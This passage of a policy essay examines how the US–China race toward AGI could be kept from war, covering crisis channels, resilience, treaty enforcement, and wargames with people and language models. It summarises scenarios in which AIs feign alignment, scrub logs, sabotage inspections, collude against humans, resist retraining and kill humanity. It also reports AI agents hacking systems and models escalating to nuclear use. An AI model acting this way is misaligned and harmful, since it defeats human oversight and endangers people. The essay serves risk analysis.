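- keep American resources and technology from helping Chinese AI;
- track what each country needs to build AGI and how close its systems are;
- run an exercise on when and how to stop China from building AGI;
- prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first.

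It would also open talks about AGI with China and allies, and balance near-term and long-term investments in AI. It would counter the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries alternatives that are compatible with democracy and respect their right to make their own choices. The last recommendation is to cushion AGI's effects on society. Offering better terms to other countries could make them less likely to unite against the United States. But preparing to stop China's programme could alarm Beijing, especially since CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but may never become its main goal.

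### Who would control the project

Even if no rival attacked and the AI stayed under control, a very small group might gain enormous power. The AI Futures Project warns that a few people, or even one person, could have the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. In Plan B, that person would probably be the president. Lifland estimates that even without an AI takeover, only half of futures would be great under Plans B and C, compared with about 58% under Plan A.

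Hastings-Woodhouse wants the American project to prepare for an attempted coup by its own members, with an emergency shutdown or military intervention if necessary. These measures might stop rogue engineers, but they are much weaker against a president, who commands the armed forces and could order the project to keep running. The board she proposes would not solve this problem, because it would only judge whether the technology is safe and would leave its strategic use to the government. Congress could require the board's consent for military or political uses as well. That would make a coup harder, but it would give an unelected board considerable power over national policy.

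## Crisis channels, resilience and limits on military AI

Governments can also try to keep the AI race from turning into a war without trying to stop the race itself. They can make themselves more resilient, arrange to talk in a crisis, keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, or separate military AI from civilian AI. These measures require much less from a rival than Plan A does, and resilience requires no agreement.

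### Riding out an attack

Cold War planners preferred nuclear forces, such as missile submarines, that could "ride out" a surprise attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this thinking to AI in a paper for RAND, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that AGI will bring a decisive strategic advantage. Their strategy is for the United States to prepare to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

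This requires an AI industry that can keep working after an attack, and defences that can keep up with a rival's fast-improving AI weapons. Mueller describes the possible attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. These include cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, which might stay secret, and missile strikes, which would not. Nuclear forces would also have to survive. In the same collection, Fearon suggests that decoys, random movements and computers cut off from outside networks would help protect them.

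Resilience makes an attack on a rival's AI programme less useful. Suppose research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A strike that destroyed 95% of a country's computing power would stretch a year of research to about four and a half years. If the country had spread out and protected its data centres so that the same strike destroyed only half, the year's work would take 17 months, and few governments would risk nuclear war to delay a rival by five months.

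Better defences also give a country that is falling behind less reason to attack early. In the earlier example of preventive war, the country's chance of winning was about to drop from 50% to 10%. If new defences kept the later chance at 40%, fighting later would be worth 20% of the stake, compared with 30% for fighting now. The country would still lose by waiting, but its rival could make up the difference with a fairly small concession.

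Resilience works even when nobody knows who attacked. Threats of retaliation are weak against a secret cyberattack, but a backup data centre is still useful, and it gives the government time to identify the attacker.

These defences can discourage an attack only if the rival knows about them. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A hidden data centre is harder to bomb, but a rival that discovers it may take it for a secret bid for dominance. Announcing two years of construction to protect data centres might also tempt a frightened rival to strike before the work is finished.

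The strategy conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres being vulnerable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on RAND's AGI blog, explicitly favours a mix of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive attack. Resilience may also appeal to people who want to win the race. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats it as a core part of competing. But resilience does not stop developers from cutting safety work short, and it would not protect a country from an AI that its own developers could not control.

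### What a crisis call can achieve

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts that no politician had ordered. A crisis channel gives the target's government a prearranged way to ask whether another government was behind such an act.

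The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly messages travelled between the two leaders. An AI channel would also need to reach officials who can find out which company's system is responsible and get someone to shut it down. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action.

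A caller can also lie. Suppose China detects an intrusion by American AI agents and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is deliberate. Washington calls to say that it was an accident. If there is a 95% chance that Washington would say this after a real accident and an 80% chance that it would say so after a deliberate attack, the call lowers China's estimate only to about 27%.

Washington would be more convincing if it did something that an attacker would avoid, such as handing over the technical details that Chinese engineers need to block the agents. If it would do this after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, China's estimate of the probability that the incident was deliberate falls to about 5%. Agreeing in advance on what to share would therefore help both governments, since officials may hesitate to give a rival such details during a crisis.

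Even the caller on a crisis line may not know who is responsible for an attack. OpenAI took a week to work out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, people playing the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their key needs was to establish who was responsible. AI can also make evidence harder to trust. A dedicated line can establish who is calling, but not whether the computer logs they send are genuine. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) that simple AI tools are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information.

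Crisis channels can help with accidents and misread signals, but only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Such channels do little to stop a preventive war, because a government that has decided to attack can use them to mislead its target.

### The channel announced in September 2026

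*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes earlier AI dialogues between American and Chinese officials as failures. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while American officials concentrated on national security and the risks of the technology.

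Interest revived in 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws experts had missed for decades. Officials quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) described alarm in both capitals and quiet discussions about an emergency channel. After Trump visited Beijing in May, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

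The two governments announced the channel after Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Subject** | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
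| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |

"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI, not AI that far exceeds human ability. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term. A Chinese spokesperson, quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, said only that China respected the American wording. The next exchange may happen when Trump and Xi meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

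Neither description specifies who would call whom, what counts as an incident, or how soon the other side must reply. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged the governments to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, which would settle what counts as an incident. An analysis from Tsinghua University's CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argued that the United States was shaping much of the discussion because China had not published a clear agenda.

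The leaders' remarks suggest that they agreed on little else. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Afterwards, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject. The channel may still prove useful, since that depends more on the people who answer it than on the leaders' speeches, but it falls far short of an agreement to slow AI development.

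### The Chinese ship

A week before the summit, CNN reported the kind of mistake that a crisis channel might be expected to catch. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It identified the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East as components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept the ship.

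The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives a fuller account of CNN's findings. An analyst working for Special Operations Command gave a chatbot secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Officials discovered this only when they looked more closely just before the operation.

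Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, argues that the incident could have led to human extinction and that people who worry about rogue AI have paid it too little attention. His account of the incident comes from CNN, as do those in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026) in the Global Times. Feng also quotes Chinese analysts on the danger of putting speed before verification. The many outlets that have carried the story add no independent confirmation.

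CNN's evidence is stronger for some details than for others. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), all four of CNN's anonymous sources said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

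The false report and the planned boarding are therefore fairly credible, but the war is speculation. In 1993, the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been riskier, particularly if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

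A channel for AI incidents would probably not have helped, because the decision-makers did not know AI was involved until the last moment. Officials who believed the report would also have been reluctant to warn Beijing that they were about to seize the cargo. The military would have gained more from labelling AI-assisted reports and having a second analyst check the original manifest. But if analysts wrote 1,000 AI-assisted reports a year, 1% contained a dangerous error, and reviewers caught 90% of the errors, about one would still get through every year.

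### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding is a political statement with no inspections, and it does not cover the sensors, maps and intelligence reports that inform the decision to launch. Some summaries, including one by AI Prompt Packs, overstate it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

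The promise addresses the risk that a computer error starts a nuclear war before anyone can intervene. Leaders have their own reasons to avoid this, so the promise should be easy to keep in normal times, but it would be harder if a government feared that a surprise attack might kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate after such an attack. Forces that can survive an attack reduce the temptation to automate retaliation, which is another argument for the Rideout strategy.

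The understanding would not stop a president from personally ordering a launch because of an AI's mistake. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. It recommends that governments examine conventional weapons, intelligence systems and even language models used in planning, as well as nuclear systems. The ship incident supports this advice, since people made every decision and still nearly acted on a chatbot's mistake. The understanding would also not prevent a government from letting AI bomb data centres with conventional weapons, as Forethought suggested for enforcing Plan A.

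### An "AI cartel"

A broader limit on military AI would require some way to recognise it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think traditional arms control is badly suited to this because AI is in a "dead zone", where military and civilian versions are often functionally the same and deeply integrated. Inspectors can observe the special facilities that nuclear weapons need, but to check AI they would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets, which few governments would allow. The collection's other contributors broadly share these doubts.

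Plan A tries to avoid the problem by counting chips regardless of their use. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. The leading states and companies would form a "cartel" with common standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols for military systems. Governments might pay more for products that met the standards and help companies cover the cost of meeting them, while companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets. Inspectors could then check military systems without examining everything else.

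If this worked, it could reduce misjudgments caused by not knowing what a rival's armed forces have. It might also make limits on particular AI weapons possible. But a government that wants an edge over its rival has a reason to keep its best military systems unmarked, and the trend is towards integrating more AI into the armed forces. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's strategy, which The Indian Express describes, would give advanced AI tools to three million military and civilian staff. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several recent deals between the Pentagon and technology companies. An analyst could also produce another false report with an ordinary commercial chatbot, which the cartel would not classify as a weapon.

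The cartel also barely limits the race for AGI. A civilian AGI could make one economy grow much faster than another or design weapons within hours, and labeling the hardware civilian would not reassure a rival that feared this.

### A universal peace treaty

Elias Carayannis and John Draper have proposed a much more ambitious measure, a Universal Global Peace Treaty. They worry that if superintelligence arrives while war is still normal, a state could use it to seek global domination, or the AI could go to war for itself. The treaty would help end existing wars and prevent new ones, and a separate convention would cover cyberweapons and AI. They hope that a world that had renounced war might also influence an AI that valued following established norms.

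States have made similar promises before. Germany, Italy and Japan signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and the UN Charter already prohibits most uses of force. Such promises can discourage aggression by giving other countries a clear reason to impose sanctions. In the example of preventive war, though, even if a declining state lost another 5% of the stake by breaking the treaty, attacking now would still be worth 25%. The treaty would work better if it settled some of the disputes that could lead to war. Taiwan would be the hardest to settle, because Beijing regards the island as part of China and could argue that a treaty between countries does not apply to it.

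## AI systems as negotiators and enforcers of peace

Most of the arrangements described so far rely on governments to keep their word, or to punish a rival that does not. In some scenarios, AI systems eventually negotiate and enforce the settlement instead, and may even control the weapons.

### The race ending of "AI 2027"

Both endings of "AI 2027" begin in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. China's DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

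In the race ending of "AI 2027", the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both countries let AI direct new factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. By 2029, both militaries have new nuclear missiles, missile interceptors, and insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers unnoticed.

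A treaty then ends the build-up. Both countries agree, at the AIs' suggestion, to replace their systems with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to help America, China and everyone else flourish. The American and Chinese AIs jointly design Consensus-1 and its hardware. Under international monitoring, America replaces all the chips that run Agent-5.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call this deal a sham because the real compromise is between the two AIs. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, had recognised in early 2028 what Agent-5 was doing. The two systems had different goals, but they did not want to fight and agreed to support each other against humans. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both and has no rival. Political leaders keep their titles but lose their power. For a while, people enjoy great wealth, new cures and unprecedented stability. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone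 with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

The treaty stops the arms race and the enforcement works, but the outcome is a disaster because Consensus-1 enforces an agreement that no human made. The arms race also helped the AIs, because commanders who feared the other country took people out of military decisions and built the robot economy that later replaced them.

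### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and start again with AIs whose reasoning people can read. They eventually build Safer-4, an aligned American superintelligence, while China's DeepCent-2 only pretends to be aligned.

In the AI 2027 scenario, human diplomacy has already failed. In December 2027, China fears that America's fivefold advantage in compute will become an insurmountable lead, and considers going to war. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither fully trusts the monitoring technology. AI lie detectors might help, since each country could ask the other's officials whether they were cheating, but Kokotajlo and colleagues expect politicians to resist a technology that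 would make it harder for them to lie. In February 2028, an American AI offers the president several strategies, including a compromise, but he chooses to try to win outright.

In July, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it does not care about China and asks what it would get for betraying the country. They agree that Safer-4 will own most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They also write a decoy treaty for the public that gives both countries almost everything they want. An AI they design together, again called Consensus-1, will enforce both the secret bargain and the public treaty. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Chinese leaders only about the decoy.

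Chip factories start making tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI, and both countries replace their old chips over several months. The build-up slows and the danger of war recedes. Around 2030, China's own AIs sabotage the government's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests. A bloodless coup and elections follow, and countries join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

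In this ending of AI 2027, the 10 to 20 executives and officials who control the American AI, including the president, hold the most power. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that this group might hand control to Congress and eventually the public, but also that it might keep control indefinitely. Rodriguez and Cox are more pessimistic and summarise the scenario's endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend this ending, and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. In a note to the scenario, they say it was harder to write than the race ending because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

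Neither ending includes a great-power war. But in the hopeful one, China's government falls partly because it agreed to install the AI that enforces the treaty, so a Chinese official who read the scenario would have a good reason to reject such a treaty.

### How an AI could make a promise binding

In the earlier example of preventive war, a declining state attacks because nothing would make its rival keep a promise later. An AI enforcer could make such a promise binding. In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 upholds the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it, so a new president cannot simply abandon the deal. As it takes over more of each country's infrastructure, a government would increasingly have to fight its own machines to break the treaty.

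Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a country breaking the treaty after both sides have replaced 30% of their systems. That country would have to fight its own replacement systems as well as everything its rival has. If each country started with 100 units of strength, the defector would have 70 against 130.

The protection is weaker when the countries are unequal. If America starts with 500 units and China with 100, an American defection at the same point would pit 350 units against 250. America would lose its advantage only after both had replaced 40% of their systems. If both worked at the same pace, China would be exposed during the early months. America could fix this by replacing the first 40% of its systems before China started. It would risk little, because those systems would still help to resist a Chinese attack. Real military power can't be reduced to a single number, as it is in this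 example, but the example suggests that the order of replacement matters.

Once most of a country's infrastructure ran the new AI, the AI itself would search for secret data centres, so inspectors would not need to find every hidden chip. Unlike Plan A's threat to destroy data centres, this enforcement does not depend on a leader choosing economic ruin.

Getting a superintelligence to follow a treaty requires solving alignment. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that anyone who could make one follow a company's rules could make it follow a treaty instead, but they accept that nobody can do either today. The method would therefore come too late to restrain a race to build the first superintelligence.

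### Inspecting the enforcer

Each country would need to check the enforcer for itself, which could be difficult. At a summit in the slowdown ending, American diplomats say they can prove that DeepCent-2 is misaligned if China lets them examine its weights, but Chinese leaders suspect a ruse. The Americans then supply tests for China to run in its own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans point out that it may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been running security at those data centres, and the talks get no further.

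AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on "AI 2027", describes a more ambitious inspection, in which the US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's AI test each other. In a week, they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. But Agent-4 has already removed incriminating evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to the other AI's most suspicious behaviour. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the president shuts Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. Chinese experts study the published results with help from an AI that has secretly allied itself with Agent-4, and most of those who reach a view lean towards the opposite conclusion.

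These stories illustrate a real difficulty, though they are not evidence that AIs would collude. People would probably need AI help to inspect a system much more capable than they are, and they would have to trust the helper too. Each country could build a simpler AI inspector in advance, on separate hardware, and refuse the treaty if the inspectors disagreed. Agreement between the inspectors would be reassuring only to the extent that they were independent.

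Neither country could be allowed to secretly control the enforcer. In the slowdown ending, a few executives and security staff could give an AI a hidden loyalty and have it pass that loyalty on to its successors. The committee responds by requiring all members to approve changes to the AI's rules and letting every member read the others' conversations with it. Two rival governments could adopt similar rules, but they would also have to show each other how they had trained the enforcer, which is much more intrusive than letting inspectors count chips.

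Both countries would also have to know what the enforcer was trying to achieve. Chinese leaders in the slowdown ending know the terms of the public treaty but not those of the secret one. Even an honest enforcer could be dangerous if the treaty contained a mistake, because an AI that resists retraining is also hard to correct. The governments could fix mistakes if the enforcer accepted any amendment they both approved, but a stronger country would then have a reason to pressure a weaker one into changing the terms.

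### The handover in "AI 2040"

In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to AIs only once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. The AIs then have the final say over nuclear weapons and other means of causing catastrophe. People keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the Chinese leader still make day-to-day decisions. If someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

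The argument for handing control to AI systems is that by this point the main dangers would come from people, who might start a nuclear war or cheat on the deal. But the handover would reverse the understanding between Biden and Xi that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Researchers would first use the confined AIs of the mid-2030s to work out how to make AIs do honest alignment research. Billions of copies could then work on the problem. In the best case, these copies would replace today's AIs with a more mathematical kind and prove that it was aligned or at least accepted correction. People would also have to decide what values to give the AIs, and different countries might choose different ones. The AIs would settle the conflicts through bargaining that people could not understand. As in "AI 2027", nobody could check the bargain directly, so its safety would depend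 on the earlier proof.

Without that proof, the handover should wait while the AIs stay confined, but waiting is also risky. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the evidence is wrong and a handover now would be catastrophic, and that five more years of research would halve this to 10%. If the US–China deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of a collapse during the wait would be 23%. If half of those collapses led to catastrophe and the rest did no harm, the total risk from waiting would be about 19%, barely below the 20% risk of handing over now. If the research instead reduced the chance of a mistake to 2%, the total risk from waiting would be about 13%.

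The AIs would not have to build superintelligence right after the handover. Making superintelligence safe would require stronger proof than trusting an expert-level AI with weapons. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion follows soon after the handover, but Astral Codex Ten says this is for the sake of the story. If the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time.

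A harder question is how much sovereignty governments would have to give up to an AI that enforces peace. An AI that could stop a nuclear launch but not a blockade of Taiwan would leave open one of the likelier routes to war. If it could also forbid the blockade, it would control a large part of foreign policy. The two countries would also need to hand over control at about the same time, because a government whose AI might refuse to retaliate would be vulnerable to a rival whose nuclear weapons were still under human control.

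### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence that enforces treaties, but researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes two early studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

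Payne then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The games covered seven kinds of crisis, including disputes over resources and fear of a first strike. On each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

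Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games. Gemini did so in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when it had no deadline, and it lost all four of its games against other models under those conditions. When it faced a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Testing only without deadlines would have given a misleading impression of the model. However, Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

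When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. A government should therefore be careful about trusting an AI with a major treaty just because it has kept minor promises.

An AI enforcer might also have to use force. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose targets in 90 simulated conflicts across three regions. All three violated the laws of war by attacking civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as the conflicts went on, with the average score for expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

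These results show that general-purpose models are not reliably peaceful, and that their behaviour can vary sharply between models and situations. They are much weaker evidence about how an AI trained specifically to keep a treaty would behave. Payne's models played national leaders in games that always produced a winner, which probably made compromise less attractive. They may also have treated the wars as fiction. Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

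Better results would not be enough to justify a handover either. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself. But a model that started one 19% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting the same result. Showing with similar confidence that the true rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 games in which the model never started one. A capable AI might also recognise that it was being tested. A proof about how the AI works would avoid some of these problems, but nobody yet knows how to produce one.

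## What happens when people play the race in tabletop games

People have also played out the AI race against each other in tabletop exercises, which began before language models could take part. Most of these games cover a much shorter period than the written scenarios, so they can show how players get into a war or reach an agreement, but not whether a peace would last until 2045.

### How Intelligence Rising works

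Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge ran Intelligence Rising as a free-form role-play in 2018 and gave it rules in 2019. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) look back on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each, and most had 8–12 players.

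Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses up to two policy actions, from a recruitment drive to a naval blockade. Each team also divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances depend on which others. Teams can keep their choices secret, and nobody knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator, who runs the game, works out all the results at once. The facilitator does this using judgement, dice, and each team's budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

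The technology tree ends in AI that is roughly AGI. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this point on the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and the story ends badly if even one system is unsafe. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two systems and 51% with three. Under these rules, a tie is more dangerous than a victory by one team unless the tied teams are also more careful.

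### How often players fought or cooperated

In many games, the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying AGI. This is the preventive attack described earlier, although the players had not necessarily read any bargaining theory. Some attacks were cyber operations to halt or steal the leader's research, and others used conventional forces. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and took over TSMC's factories. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

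It is hard to say more precisely how common these attacks were, because the facilitators filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write in their summary that races "often" lead the losing side to take military action, but in their more detailed results they write that this happened in "quite a few games". Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), which reported on the same research, used "sometimes".

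Agreements to slow down or to build AGI jointly were rare. When players reached one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. This can happen even if most players are fairly honest. If each of four teams had an 80% chance of complying, all four would comply only 41% of the time. If each had a 95% chance, all four would comply 81% of the time.

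Players seldom invested in verification early enough, even though it would have helped them. The facilitator made cheating harder if players had put more effort into verification. Because this effect was built into the rules, the games can't be used as evidence that verification works.

### What helped cooperation

The best results came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and then signed a treaty with strong verification. Pausing before anyone reached AGI also helped, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that this is perhaps less realistic. National control of AI companies made coordination easier, and the Chinese team usually achieved it with less resistance than the American team. American companies more often promised their government one thing and did another in secret.

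The facilitators also came to think that a good outcome often depends on whoever gets AGI first promising that countries with different systems of government can keep their independence and values. Few of the written scenarios discuss this promise in detail. In several games, a team did careful safety work and still failed because a rival started a war to avoid living permanently under the winner's values.

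This promise would make restraint easier because governments would be less afraid of losing the race. In the earlier stag hunt, a government that expected to survive losing needed less confidence that its rival would hold back before doing so itself than one that saw losing as no better than catastrophe.

However, the winner could break its promise once it had AGI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the parties would have to build technical safeguards into their AI systems and inspect each other's work to verify them, which would require unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive national security technology. The promise also would not satisfy a government that wants more than to be left alone, and they say such an agreement might not settle disputes like those over Taiwan and the two Koreas.

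In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team that was about to deploy AGI the choice to wait, and no team ever delayed because of safety concerns. This result doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how often something happened. Many of these players already knew and cared about AI risk, but they also knew the game was about to end, so a team that waited might never get another turn. A real government wouldn't face that time limit and might find it easier to wait.

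### A session in Paris

In 2025, TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* described a tabletop game with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, and by 2026 in the game, the United States and China were close to a confrontation.

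At that point, human-level AI was achievable by 2027, but no team had spent anything on safety that turn. The moderator warned that a catastrophe was only a matter of time and that the teams' best hope was to work together. They kept racing, and in 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

The session usefully illustrates why avoiding war isn't enough, because the world ended without the invasion that everyone had feared. It is weaker evidence about the chip ban, because it was the moderator who ruled that the ban increased the danger to Taiwan. A moderator who thought, as some do, that export controls keep China too weak to fight could have ruled the other way.

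### American advisers in a crisis

The RAND games in the Infinite Potential series are shorter and narrower. In a typical session, 10–16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Many play the US president's senior security advisers and must recommend a response. The crisis develops over two turns and usually worsens in the second. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 sessions of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player-hours. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the centre responsible for the series has now run hundreds of simulations.

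RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times and reported on it in October 2025. In the scenario, American intelligence finds that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims it already has AGI and asks the government for support.

The players disagreed mainly about what they were afraid of. According to RAND, those who worried most about falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted more aggressive action, fast enough to bypass normal government procedures.

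This supports the idea that belief in a decisive strategic advantage makes conflict more likely. It also suggests that changing the president's advisers could change American policy even if the intelligence about China stayed the same. The players wanted a way to assess quickly whether such an advantage was real. It would be most useful if it were in place before the crisis, since an assessment by one's own intelligence agencies is hard to dispute while the president is waiting for an answer.

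RAND's Robot Insurgency games, which it ran four times in 2025, begin with a cyberattack of unknown origin that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players thought a Chinese attack would be an act of war requiring an assertive response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If rogue AI agents were responsible, players wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks, which would be hard to combine with the first response. In the second turn, they learned that the attackers were rogue agents, so anyone who had begun mobilising against China had antagonised the country whose help they now needed.

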